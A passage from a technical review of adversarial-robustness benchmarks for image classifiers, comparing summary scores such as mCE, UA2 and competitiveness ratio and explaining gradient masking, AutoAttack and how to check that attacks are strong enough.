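| Elastic | L2 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Wood | L∞ | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Glitch | L∞ | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Kaleidoscope | L∞ | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| Pixel | L2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Snow | L2 | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| Gabor | L∞ | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.06 |

These sizes are not comparable with those in the earlier tables, even for attacks with the same name. For example, the old Elastic attack capped the length of each local shift, while the new one caps the L2 norm of its settings.

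Kaufmann and colleagues do not say why they dropped the scaling, but the computation it requires may have been one reason. Ten training runs for each of the suite's nineteen attacks would mean adversarially training 190 networks, on a dataset with ten times as many images as ImageNet-100. Fixed strengths let them add attacks without training anything, and a raw accuracy is easier to understand than a ratio.

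The new version has two drawbacks. Its range is much narrower, with the high strength between 2.3 and 6 times the low one, whereas the largest size in the 2020 text is at least 32 times the smallest for every attack. The medium strengths of different attacks are also no longer calibrated against each other. An L2-trained ResNet-50 keeps 39.7% accuracy under medium JPEG and 0.3% under medium Kaleidoscope. Without a reference network, the second figure could mean that the model is unusually weak against overlaid shapes, or that no current training method protects against them at that strength. The human study found that people can still recognise the Kaleidoscope images, but that doesn't show whether a network could learn to do so.

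To check whether the 0.3% reflects a real failure to generalise, an evaluator could train one network on Kaleidoscope at medium strength, which would take much less compute than a full calibration. If that network reached 50%, the failure would be real. If it stayed near zero, the evaluator should test a lower strength before drawing conclusions about the model.

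## Combining many results into one score

Testing a model on ImageNet-C gives 75 error rates, and testing it on MultiRobustBench gives 181 accuracies. To rank models on either benchmark, evaluators have to reduce each model's results to a single number. They must decide whether to divide each result by a reference score, and whether to average the results or report only the worst one. Either decision can change which model ranks first.

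| Score | Reference score | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| mCE | AlexNet's error on each corruption | How many errors does the model make on corrupted images, compared with AlexNet? |
| Relative mCE | The rise in AlexNet's error on each corruption | How much does corruption raise the model's error, compared with AlexNet's? |
| UA2 | None | How often is the model right if eight attacks are equally common? |
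| Average CR | Accuracy of ResNet-18s trained on each attack | How close does the model come, on average, to networks trained on the attack? |
| Worst-case CR | The same | How close does it come where it compares least well? |
| Stability constant | Error of the same ResNet-18s, as a measure of attack strength | How sharply can accuracy change between attacks of similar difficulty? |

### How the choice of score can reverse a ranking

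The table compares two invented models on three attacks. For each attack, the reference is the accuracy of a network trained on that attack, and the last two columns give each model's accuracy as a percentage of the reference.

| Attack | Reference (%) | Model A (%) | Model B (%) | A, scaled | B, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 80 | 64 | 48 | 80 | 60 |
| Warp | 50 | 20 | 15 | 40 | 30 |
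| Snow | 20 | 8 | 18 | 40 | 90 |

These results support four different summaries.

| Summary | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | (64 + 20 + 8) / 3 = 30.7 | (48 + 15 + 18) / 3 = 27.0 | A |
| Scaled mean | (80 + 40 + 40) / 3 = 53.3 | (60 + 30 + 90) / 3 = 60.0 | B |
| Lowest accuracy | 8 | 15 | B |
| Lowest scaled accuracy | 40 | 30 | A |

Model A makes fewer mistakes overall, so it has the higher plain mean. Scaling gives snow more weight, which puts model B ahead. One extra point of accuracy adds 5 points to the scaled result for snow (100/20) but 1.25 points for fog (100/80). The worst-case scores with and without scaling also rank the models differently, because model A's lowest accuracy is on snow, where even a network trained on snow does badly.

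Dividing the totals instead of the individual results gives 92/150 = 61.3% for model A and 81/150 = 54.0% for model B. This always ranks models in the same order as the plain mean, because every model's total is divided by the same number. UAR divides totals in this way for a single attack, and mUAR averages the UARs of several attacks.

### mCE and its weak reference

For each corruption c, Hendrycks and Dietterich add up a model's error rates E at the five severities s and divide by AlexNet's total. The mean corruption error, mCE, is the average over the 15 corruptions:

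$$\text{CE}_c=100\times\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}},\qquad \text{mCE}=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{c}\text{CE}_c.$$

Under JPEG compression, for example, AlexNet's error averages 60.7% and a ResNet-50's about 46.7%, so the ResNet-50's corruption error is 77. The average of this score over all 15 corruptions is 76.7.

Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a model's error on each corruption by AlexNet's error because corruptions differ in difficulty. Fog, for example, often hides an object more than a change in brightness does. AlexNet's error ranges from 56.5% for brightness to 92.3% for impulse noise, so one percentage point of error on brightness counts about 1.6 times as much as one on impulse noise. A weak reference like AlexNet is suitable because its errors are never close to zero. A strong modern reference might make almost no errors on brightness, and tiny differences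 between models on that corruption could dominate the average. Keeping the reference fixed also lets researchers compare scores published years apart.

Any baseline with reasonably large errors gives a usable score, but the choice of baseline changes the score and the weight of each corruption. Their remark that any baseline will do is therefore only partly true. The published results are detailed enough to recalculate the ResNet-50's score with other baselines.

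| Reference | Score of the same ResNet-50 |
|---|---|
| AlexNet | 76.7 |
| ResNet-18 | about 91 |
| None (plain average error) | about 61 |

Papers use the name "mCE" for all three kinds of score. *PDE+* (2023) uses a ResNet-18 as the reference for corrupted CIFAR images, and *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Deep Model Robustness* (2021) does not divide by a reference model's error. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (2023) allows any baseline and gives the score as a fraction, so a value above 1 means the model is less robust than the baseline. Even with AlexNet as the reference, scores may not match exactly because, as *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) points out, researchers have prepared the ImageNet-C images in slightly different ways. That paper therefore states whose AlexNet numbers it used and reports the plain average error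 alongside mCE.

### Relative mCE and the penalty for clean accuracy

A model can have a low mCE simply because it is good at classifying images in general. Relative mCE is meant to isolate the damage done by corruption, by subtracting the error on clean images first:

$$\text{Relative CE}_c=100\times\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E_{s,c}-E_{\text{clean}}\big)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}-E_{\text{clean}}^{\text{AlexNet}}\big)}.$$

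Relative mCE is again the average over 15 corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich print the formula without the inner brackets, which leaves it unclear whether to subtract the clean error once or at every severity. *Representation Learning via Invariant Causal Mechanisms* (2020) includes the brackets, which mean subtracting it at every severity, and only this reading reproduces the original results. For the ResNet-50 under JPEG compression, subtracting once would give 81, but the published value is 132.

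That value of 132 also shows how the measure can penalise accuracy. JPEG compression raises the ResNet-50's error by 22.8 points, from 23.9% to 46.7%, and AlexNet's by 17.2 points, from 43.5% to 60.7%. The ResNet-50 makes fewer errors on both clean and compressed images but gets the worse score because it had more accuracy to lose. If its clean error fell to 20% and its error on compressed images stayed the same, its relative error would rise to about 155.

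At the other extreme, a classifier that gave every image the same label would be wrong 99.9% of the time with or without corruption. Its relative mCE would be a perfect 0, while its mCE would be about 129.

The two scores lead to different accounts of the progress made after AlexNet.

| Network | Clean error (%) | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| VGG-11 | 31.0 | 93.5 | 123.3 |
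| ResNet-18 | 30.2 | 84.7 | 103.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6 | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0 | 62.2 | 80.1 |

Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness in itself had barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet, and that better clean accuracy explained most of the improvement in mCE. That conclusion depends on measuring the decline in accuracy by subtraction. Averaged over all the corruptions, ResNet-50 loses about 37 points of accuracy and AlexNet about 35, so there appears to be no progress. But ResNet-50 looks considerably more robust when the decline is measured as a proportion, because it keeps 51% of its clean accuracy and AlexNet keeps only 37%. There is no arithmetic reason to prefer either comparison. Effective robustness is a more direct test of whether robustness has improved, because it compares a model with the trend across ordinary models.

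The penalty is avoidable, since the ResNeXt-101 has both the lowest clean error and the lowest relative mCE in the table. A low relative mCE is therefore good evidence of robustness when clean accuracy is also high, but if clean accuracy is low, it may only mean that the model had little accuracy to lose.

Relative mCE also needs a reference whose accuracy falls substantially under every corruption. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (Koddenbrock, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) used a version of CLIP as the reference instead of AlexNet. In a test on facial expressions, another image-and-text model, ALIGN, had an mCE of 1.20 but a relative mCE of 14.78, where the reference scores 1 on both. ALIGN had a real weakness, since slight noise reduced its accuracy almost to chance. But some corruptions hardly affected the CLIP reference, and dividing by such a small decline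 can produce a very large ratio from a moderate difference.

Koddenbrock and colleagues compared seven CLIP variants on driving images. ViT-B/32 had the highest clean accuracy (82%) and the best mCE (0.84), but the worst relative error (6.59). The first two numbers matter more when choosing a model for a car, because they reflect how often the model will be wrong.

### UA2 as a plain mean

UA2, the score in the 2023 version of ImageNet-UA, is the plain mean of a model's accuracies under the eight core attacks:

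$$\text{UA2}(f)=\frac{1}{8}\sum_{A}\text{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_A,f).$$

Here ε_A is the fixed size for attack A at the chosen strength.

A plain mean is easy to interpret but can depend heavily on one attack if models differ widely on it. The table compares two of the strongest models that Kaufmann and colleagues tested, using results for medium-strength attacks. One is DINOv2, a large network pretrained without labels. The other is ViT-base, a smaller vision transformer trained on L∞ attacks of size 4/255.

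| Attack | DINOv2 (%) | ViT-base, L∞ training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 14.3 | 52.6 |
| Elastic | 42.6 | 26.3 |
| Wood | 39.7 | 47.2 |
| Glitch | 17.7 | 13.8 |
| Kaleidoscope | 46.2 | 8.1 |
| Pixel | 17.2 | 11.9 |
| Snow | 14.2 | 27.1 |
| Gabor | 29.9 | 19.5 |
| UA2 | 27.7 | 25.8 |

DINOv2 leads the vision transformer by about 2 points only because it has a 38-point advantage on Kaleidoscope. Without Kaleidoscope, DINOv2 would average 25.1% and the vision transformer 28.3%. Kaleidoscope has 12.5% of the weight, and the ranking reverses if its weight falls below about 8%. UA2 therefore gives little reason to prefer either model overall.

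### Competitiveness ratio

Dai and colleagues object to plain means because the difficulty of the attacks can bias them. Their competitiveness ratio, CR, divides the accuracy under each attack by a reference before combining the results:

$$\text{CR}_{\text{avg}}(h)=\frac{100}{|K|}\sum_{P\in K}\frac{\text{acc}(h,P)}{\text{acc}^*(P)},\qquad \text{CR}_{\text{worst}}(h)=100\times\min_{P\in K}\frac{\text{acc}(h,P)}{\text{acc}^*(P)}.$$

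In these formulas, acc(h, P) is the accuracy of model h under attack P, and K is the set of test conditions. The reference, acc*(P), is ideally the best accuracy that any model of the kind under study can reach, but Dai and colleagues use the average accuracy of three ResNet-18s trained on the attack. A larger network can therefore score above 100 on a condition. They accept this because they want the score to reflect improvements in architecture.

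They also criticise mUAR, the average UAR, because it weights attacks equally and so may still be biased by difficulty. This objection is weak, since UAR already divides each attack's total by its own reference, and the leaderboard's average CR also weights attack types equally. CR differs mainly in dividing at each strength separately, which gives strong attacks more influence but means that a very low reference accuracy can distort the score, as in the earlier JPEG example.

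Dai and colleagues also tried dividing the average accuracy by the average reference, and the lowest accuracy by the lowest reference. The first ratio gave the same top three models as average CR. The second gave the same top three as worst-case CR, but in reverse order.

#### The leaderboard results

The leaderboard tests 16 CIFAR-10 models against nine attack types at twenty strengths each, which required 2,880 evaluations. It ranks the models separately by average CR and worst-case CR.

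| Ranking | Place | Defence | Clean accuracy (%) | CR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1 | Training on L1, L2 and L∞ attacks with learned noise and extra data | 88.87 | 67.76 |
| Average | 2 | L2 training with a million synthetic images | 91.79 | 65.44 |
| Average | 3 | As in first place, without extra data | 81.45 | 63.54 |
| Worst case | 1 | LPIPS training with a penalty for unstable outputs | 72.47 | 3.30 |
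| Worst case | 2 | LPIPS training | 71.58 | 3.04 |
| Worst case | 3 | Training for stability under random changes, without attacks | 72.14 | 2.47 |

The three models with the best worst-case scores rank fourth to sixth by average score. They also have the lowest clean accuracies of all 16 models, and Dai and colleagues suggest there may be a trade-off. The evidence for a trade-off is weak, since two of the three models use nearly the same training method.

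An average CR of 67.76 means that, on a typical test condition, the best model reaches about two thirds of the accuracy of a network trained for that condition. A worst-case CR of 3.30 means that, under at least one attack, the model's accuracy is 3.3% of that of the network trained for that attack. Because the trained network's accuracy cannot exceed 100%, the model's accuracy is at most 3.3%.

The differences at the top of the worst-case ranking matter little in practice. A program that labelled every image "cat" would be right 10% of the time under any attack, because CIFAR-10 has ten equally common categories. Its worst-case CR would be at least 10, which would put it at the top of the ranking. The gap between first and second place is 0.26, which corresponds to at most 26 of the 10,000 test images if the same attack determines both scores.

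Warping attacks are probably responsible for many of the low scores. The highest average CR for any model is 38.48 on Elastic and 50.35 on StAdv, both of which shift pixels. The models with these scores rank only seventh and sixth overall, so the overall average is a poor guide to robustness against warping.

### The stability constant

The leaderboard also lists the stability constant, the steepest change in accuracy between an attack in the knowledge set and another of similar strength. Dai and colleagues count two attacks as similar in strength if the reference ResNet-18s' error on them differs by at most 3 percentage points.

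The constants of models trained on attacks range from 457.71 to 5,823, which is too large to interpret as an ordinary rate of change. Because two accuracies can differ by at most 100 points, the leading worst-case model's constant of 4,947 must come from two attacks whose measured strengths differ by at most about 0.02 points, or roughly two test images. Retraining the reference networks would probably change their errors by more than that, so it could change the constant considerably. Tightening the limit from 3 points to 1 left the constants of all these models unchanged, which is consistent with near-ties in attack strength determining them.

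The model trained without attacks has a constant of only 1.75 because its knowledge set contains only clean images, and few attacks are close enough to clean images in difficulty to form a pair. With the 1-point limit, its constant falls to 0, although the model is no more stable. The MultiRobustBench website therefore advises using the constant mainly to compare defences trained against the same attacks. Among the four models trained on L2 attacks, for example, the constant ranges from 457.71 to 1,110. Even for these comparisons, a plot of accuracy against attack strength would be easier to interpret.

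### Average or worst case

An average requires an assumption about how often each attack occurs. The leaderboard gives each of its 181 conditions the same weight, which nobody has checked against real attacks. Evaluators can test how much this assumption matters by finding the frequency at which two models tie. In the invented example, model A is 16 points better on fog and 5 points better on warp, but 10 points worse on snow. If fog and warp are equally common, model A has the higher expected accuracy unless snow makes up more than 51% of cases. A user who expects snow in a tenth of cases can therefore choose model A without knowing the exact frequency.

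Averages can also hide complete failures. With 181 conditions, a model that matched the reference on all but one, and got every image wrong on that one, would still have an average CR of 99.4. If it failed at all twenty strengths of one attack type, its average would still be 89.0. An attacker who discovered that weakness would use it every time, and the average would then be almost useless for predicting how well the model would perform.

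The worst-case score needs no assumption about how often each perturbation occurs, but it depends on a single attack at a single strength. Adding a stronger version of an attack can lower the score but never raise it, so scores from different test sets are not comparable. The score also does not reflect improvement on other conditions, so a defence that doubled its accuracy on 180 conditions but stayed the same on its worst one would get the same score as before.

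Neither worst-case score in the invented example covers an attacker who can choose a different attack for each image. Union accuracy does, because it counts an image as correct only if every attack fails on it. If a model has 60% accuracy under each of two attacks, its union accuracy can range from 60%, if both attacks succeed on the same images, down to 20%, if they succeed on entirely different ones. Dai and colleagues note that one extremely hard attack can dominate this measure, and they scale worst-case CR to correct for difficulty. However, a real attacker has no reason to avoid an attack that is hard for everyone to defend against, so unscaled accuracy is more relevant to security decisions, provided that the attack leaves the image recognisable.

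An average weighted by the measured frequency of each condition suits weather and sensor faults. Union accuracy is a better fit when an attacker has full access to the model. If a product has minimum requirements, a separate threshold for each attack may be better than any single score. The framework of Dai and colleagues allows such thresholds, and a model passes only if it meets all of them.

### What to publish with a summary score

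Any summary can be calculated from the full results, but nobody can recover the full results from a summary. An evaluator should therefore publish:

1. Clean accuracy, and a full table of accuracy for every attack at every strength.
2. The reference score for each condition, with the network and training method behind it.
3. The exact formula, including the weights and whether the division comes before or after the averaging.
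4. The attack and strength that determine the worst case, along with the next few lowest results. These show whether the model has one isolated weakness or several.
5. Separate averages for seen and unseen perturbations, and for each attack type.
6. A file recording which images each attack fooled, so that others can calculate union accuracy for any set of attacks.

The MultiRobustBench website shows some of this detail in graphs. Users can plot a model's accuracy against attack strength, compare it with networks trained on each attack, and recalculate the scores for a set of attacks they choose.

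Evaluators should also check whether the ranking changes under another reasonable summary. If it does, they should name the attacks that cause the change, such as Kaleidoscope in the comparison of DINOv2 and the vision transformer.

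## Checking that the attacks are strong enough

An image counts as safe whenever the attack fails, so measured adversarial accuracy is only an upper bound on the true worst-case accuracy, and a weak attack can leave that bound far too high. Nobody can compute the exact value for a large network. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of robust models, that computing it for Lp attacks is NP-hard even on a single-layer network, which means no known method does it efficiently. Certified methods give a lower bound by proving that no allowed change can alter a prediction, but they often badly underestimate robustness.

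An attack gives an upper bound on a model's accuracy under perturbation, and a proof can give a lower bound. Occasionally the two are close. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) tested a network that classifies handwritten digits and was proven to be at least 93.32% accurate under L∞ changes of up to 0.3 (with pixel values from 0 to 1). The paper's attacks reduced its accuracy to 93.96%, so the true value lies within a range of 0.64 points. The network's developers had reported 96.38%, at least 2.4 points too high. Most models have no useful lower bound, so an evaluator can only make the attack as strong as possible.

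### Gradient masking

PGD relies on the gradient to show which changes would raise the loss. If the gradient is zero or misleading, the search fails even when a harmful perturbation is close by. Researchers call this gradient masking. It can happen by accident, because the gradient of the cross-entropy loss shrinks when a model is very confident:

$$\nabla_x \text{CE}=(p_y-1)\,\nabla_x z_y+\sum_{i\neq y}p_i\,\nabla_x z_i.$$

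Here $z_i$ is the raw score for category i, $p_i$ is its probability after softmax, and y is the correct category. As $p_y$ approaches 1, every multiplier in the formula approaches 0. For example, if there are two categories and the correct one leads by 2, its probability is 0.88 and the multipliers are −0.12 and 0.12. Multiplying all the model's scores by 100 leaves every prediction the same, so the model is exactly as robust as before, but the lead becomes 200 and the multipliers shrink to around ±10⁻⁸⁷. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds them to zero, so PGD has no direction to follow.

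Croce and Hein found that almost every entry of the gradient was zero in a published CIFAR-10 defence, and that PGD was ineffective against it. Dividing the model's scores by a constant, which changes no prediction, made PGD much more effective.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, lists three other causes of masking: operations that have no usable gradient, randomness that makes the gradient noisy, and long chains of computation that make the gradient explode or vanish. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a leading conference and found that seven relied on such effects. Attacks designed to get around the masking could defeat them.

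### DINOv2's flat accuracy curve

DINOv2, which has the highest UA2 in the 2023 results at 27.7%, shows how easily an evaluator can miss a weak attack. Kaufmann and colleagues first attacked its large version with plain PGD under L∞ limits. They then used APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, and finally added a targeted APGD with a different loss. The table compares the ImageNet accuracy, in percent, of DINOv2 and a ResNet-50 trained on L∞ attacks of size 8/255.

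| Model and attack | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, PGD | 16.7 | 15.3 | 14.4 |
| DINOv2, APGD | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| DINOv2, APGD and targeted APGD | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ResNet-50, PGD | 46.8 | 38.9 | 23.9 |
| ResNet-50, APGD | 46.2 | 37.9 | 22.6 |
| ResNet-50, APGD and targeted APGD | 43.6 | 33.8 | 18.4 |

The PGD results alone gave reason to suspect that the attack was too weak against DINOv2. DINOv2's accuracy fell from 86.1% on clean images to 16.7% at a limit of 2/255, but raising the limit to 8/255 lowered it by only another 2.3 points. The ResNet-50 lost about half of its remaining accuracy over the same increase. Even a robust model can resist small changes to an image and fail on larger ones, so it would be odd if DINOv2, which failed on most images at the smallest limit, could still withstand a limit four times as large on one image in seven. More likely, PGD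 could not make progress on those images, even when it was allowed larger changes.

The PGD attack took 50 steps of about 1/255 each, enough to cross the whole allowed range even at 8/255. If it used cross-entropy loss, as is usual, most of the improvement came from APGD's better choice of steps, because the first APGD attack uses the same loss. Kaufmann and colleagues do not diagnose the cause. The pattern fits gradient masking, but a poorly chosen step size could also have contributed.

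On ImageNet-100, DINOv2 looked more robust than the ResNet-50 under PGD, a weak attack, but less robust under stronger attacks. At 8/255, DINOv2's accuracy was 37.7% under PGD and 0.0% under the stronger attacks, while the ResNet-50's was 15.7% and 13.6%.

### Whether DINOv2's UA2 score is too high

The eight attacks used to compute UA2 also rely on PGD, but they adjust the settings of a visual effect instead of pixel values. DINOv2's UA2 of 27.7% may therefore also be too high. Kaufmann and colleagues did not repeat those attacks with a stronger optimiser, so the size of any error is unknown. The L∞ result does not imply that the true UA2 is zero, because searching over snowflakes or warps is a different problem from searching over pixels.

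Even a small error could change the ranking, because the best adversarially trained model in the table, a vision transformer, is only 1.9 points behind. A better optimiser might lower that model's score too, but probably by less if the model behaves like the ResNet-50. The stronger attacks reduced the ResNet-50's L∞ accuracy by 3 to 6 points and DINOv2's by 14 to 17.

DINOv2's accuracies under four of the UA2 attacks are also close to its plateau under PGD: 14.2% for Snow, 14.3% for JPEG, 17.2% for Pixel and 17.7% for Glitch. This may be a coincidence, but if the model classifies largely the same images correctly under all four attacks and the L∞ attack, the optimiser is probably failing on those images. An evaluator could check this by recording which images the model misclassifies under each attack. Comparing results at the benchmark's low, medium and high strengths would also show whether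 accuracy stays flat as any of the attacks gets stronger.

### AutoAttack

The two APGD attacks come from AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein designed so that evaluators would not have to tune an attack for every model. It has four parts:

- APGD with the cross-entropy loss.
- Targeted APGD, which tries to push each image into each of the nine most likely wrong categories, using a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores.
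- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error.
- Square Attack, a random search that looks only at the model's output scores and needs no gradients.

AutoAttack counts an image as correctly classified only if all four of its attacks fail on it. Kaufmann and colleagues say they tested DINOv2 with AutoAttack but list only the first two attacks. Adding the other two could not have changed the result for DINOv2, whose accuracy was already zero, but it might have lowered the ResNet-50's accuracy a little further.

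APGD works like this.

1. Begin with a step size of twice the limit ε, so that the search can move quickly around the allowed range.
2. Pause at set checkpoints, which come after 22, 41 and 57 steps in a run of 100, and then more often.
3. Halve the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the search has stalled.
4. After halving, return to the best point found so far and continue from there.

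The second loss, the difference of logits ratio, deals with confident models:

$$\text{DLR}=\frac{r-z_y}{h_1-h_3}.$$

Here $r$ is the highest score among the wrong categories, and $h_1$ and $h_3$ are the highest and third-highest scores overall. The loss rises as $r$ approaches the correct category's score. If the scores are 10, 8 and 5, and the first category is correct, the loss is −2/5 = −0.4. Multiplying all the scores by 100 gives −200/500, which is still −0.4. The targeted attack uses a variant of this formula that compares the correct category with the wrong category chosen as the target.

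Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from published defences. Accuracy was lower than originally reported for all but one of them, by more than 10 points for 13 and by more than 30 points for 8. The table shows five CIFAR-10 defences, each labelled with its paper's first author. All figures are percentages.

| Defence | Clean | Reported | All four | APGD | Targeted APGD | FAB | Square |
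|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry (2018) | 87.14 | 47.04 | 44.04 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 |
| Atzmon (2019) | 81.30 | 43.17 | 40.22 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 |
| Pang (2020) | 93.52 | 31.4 | 0.00 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 |
| Chan (2020) | 93.79 | 15.5 | 0.26 | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 |
| Xiao (2020) | 79.28 | 52.4 | 18.50 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 |

For the Mądry model, which uses ordinary adversarial training, the three gradient-based parts give accuracies within half a point of each other. For the Pang model, APGD with cross-entropy leaves an accuracy of 89.48%, while another part reduces it to zero. An evaluator who had run only APGD with cross-entropy would have concluded that the Pang model was extremely robust, so this attack is not reliable by itself, even though it exposed most of DINOv2's weakness.

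### RobustBench's entry rules

RobustBench uses AutoAttack to rank models at fixed L∞ and L2 sizes. Because some designs defeat standard attacks without being more robust, it accepts only models that meet three conditions:

1. The model has gradients that are generally not zero.
2. It always gives the same output for the same input.
3. It does not run an optimisation procedure while classifying an image.

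Developers who submit to the leaderboard have to publish a paper describing their method and share the trained network, so that the maintainers can run the evaluation themselves. The leaderboard also accepts results from outside attacks and shows the lowest accuracy anyone has found for each network.

AutoAttack also warns users when Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient-based attacks. An attack with full access to the model should do better than one that sees only its outputs, so this result suggests that the gradients are misleading. The Xiao model in the table prompted the warning. It keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change in the image can change which values it keeps. Restarting Square Attack from 30 random points instead of one lowered the model's accuracy from 18.50% to 7.40%. AutoAttack had correctly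 shown that the reported 52.4% was far too high, but its own estimate was still more than twice the accuracy found with the extra restarts.

The rules make the rankings more trustworthy but exclude some defences. For example, a model that uses an optimisation procedure to clean up each image before classifying it is not eligible, so its developers need another way to test it.

### Adaptive evaluation

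An adaptive attack is one that the evaluator designs for a particular model, knowing how its defence works. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carlini, Athalye and colleagues consider adaptive attacks the most important part of any paper proposing a defence. Existing attacks were tuned on existing defences, so they may fail against a new defence for reasons unrelated to robustness.

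Two standard adjustments deal with common kinds of gradient masking. If one component of a model has no useful gradient, the evaluator uses the real component in the forward pass and a smooth approximation of it to compute the gradient. If the model is randomised, the evaluator averages the gradient over many runs. Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients per step against one randomised model and reduced its accuracy from a reported 52.8% to 26.3%.

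An attack adapted to a defence can still be weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined thirteen published defences, nearly all of which the developers had already tested with adaptive attacks. The new attacks substantially lowered the accuracy of every defence, mostly to the level of an undefended or standard baseline model. They used no new techniques and were simpler than the original attacks. Common mistakes in the original evaluations included leaving out part of the defence and using a loss that could rise without bringing the model closer to an error.

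Tramèr and colleagues picked the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so the results do not show what share of all defences would fail. But they suggest that a developer's own adaptive evaluation is weak evidence of robustness. No single strategy worked on all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. AutoAttack can still serve as a minimum test, which is how Croce and Hein propose using it. Low accuracy under AutoAttack proves that a model is weak, but a model that scores well still needs testing with stronger attacks.

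### Why most other attacks have no standard ensemble

AutoAttack works on pixel changes inside an Lp limit, and some of its parts depend on that limit more than others. Square Attack tries changes suited to pixel norms, and FAB measures distance from the original image in pixel space. Neither can use snow or wood grain to attack a model without a redesign. RobustBench lists optimised corruptions and unseen perturbations only as possible future additions.

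APGD is more flexible. It needs only a loss with a gradient and a limit that it can enforce, and the settings of the ImageNet-UA attacks already have L2 or L∞ limits. An evaluator could therefore replace PGD with APGD in all eight core attacks, and use the targeted loss as well. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest comparing with AutoAttack in future work. The evaluator would still need to test the replacement, because the visual effect can create gradient problems and a starting step of 2ε may not suit every effect. A gradient-free search over the same settings would also be useful, since both APGD attacks depend on gradients.

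Some perturbations have so few parameters that an evaluator can try a fine grid of their values. A rotation combined with a shift, for example, has only three: the angle and the horizontal and vertical distances. A grid search does not use gradients, so gradient masking cannot affect the result. Carlini and colleagues recommend rotations and shifts for testing defences that claim general robustness.

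### Minimum-norm ensembles

AutoAttack also tests only one distortion size at a time, so a single run would not reveal a flat curve like DINOv2's. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, instead combine attacks that look for the smallest change that fools the model on each image. If d(x) is the size of the smallest change found for image x, the accuracy at every size follows from one set of results:

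$$\rho(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\mathbf{1}\{d(x)>\varepsilon\}.$$

If the smallest changes that make a model misclassify each of four images have sizes 0.3, 0.6, 1.1 and 2.0, its accuracy on those images is 75% when changes of up to 0.5 are allowed and 25% when changes of up to 1.5 are allowed.

They also measure how close an attack comes to the best known result. They run a pool of attacks, keep the smallest change that any of them found for each image, and call the resulting curve the attack frontier. An attack's score is

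$$\text{AOI}=\frac{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_{\max}-\text{area under the attack's curve}}{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_{\max}-\text{area under the frontier}},$$

where ρ(0) is clean accuracy and ε_max is the size at which the frontier reaches zero. If clean accuracy is 0.9, ε_max is 1, and the two areas are 0.45 and 0.40, the score is 0.45/0.50 = 90%. To build an ensemble, they repeatedly give more computation to whichever attack raises the average score most for its cost. They chose the ensembles using 17 models and tested them on 13 others.

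At the standard perturbation sizes, the largest ensemble of attacks reduced accuracy further than AutoAttack did, by an average of 1.5 points for L2 and 0.6 points for L1, but it was 0.2 points weaker for L∞. Measuring the whole curve of accuracy against perturbation size brings a larger benefit. When Scionis and colleagues varied the L2 size on CIFAR-10, 17 of 20 defences moved by at least five places in AutoAttack's ranking. Testing several norms also reveals failures to generalise. The CIFAR-10 model that ranks first over the whole L∞ curve ranks 14th for L1 and 16th for L2.

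The method can also save computation. More searching can only lower a model's curve, so if a brief search already puts a new model's curve below an established model's final curve, further searching cannot change their ranking.

Scionis and colleagues include only gradient-based attacks and acknowledge that these do not faithfully evaluate models with masked gradients. If every attack in the pool fails for the same reason, an attack can score close to 100% and still be far from the true worst case. The ensembles do not yet cover effects such as snow, but the approach could, because it needs only a distance for each image. For the ImageNet-UA attacks, that distance could be the size of the smallest harmful settings.

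### Five checks, in order

Carlini and colleagues give a long list of checks but warn that it is neither necessary nor sufficient for a sound evaluation. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) similarly argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that five widely used signs of masking do not cover every case. A failed check is more informative than a passed one. After a failure, the measured accuracy is still a valid upper bound on robust accuracy, but the evaluator should not use it to rank the model until the attack works properly.

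1. Take more steps. If doubling the number of steps lowers accuracy noticeably, the original search stopped too early. If accuracy stays the same, the search may have finished or may be stuck. Croce and Hein found that PGD's loss usually levels off after a few steps, so the evaluator should also try different step sizes.

2. Restart from several random points, and count an image as correct only if every run fails on it. Carlini and colleagues suggest at least ten starting points. If accuracy keeps falling as runs are added, the search is getting stuck in different places, as it did with the Xiao model. Comparing the averages of separate runs is not enough. Kaufmann and colleagues repeated their UA2 tests of two ResNet-50s with five random seeds and found a standard deviation of at most 0.1 points, but a search that masking blocks could give equally consistent results.

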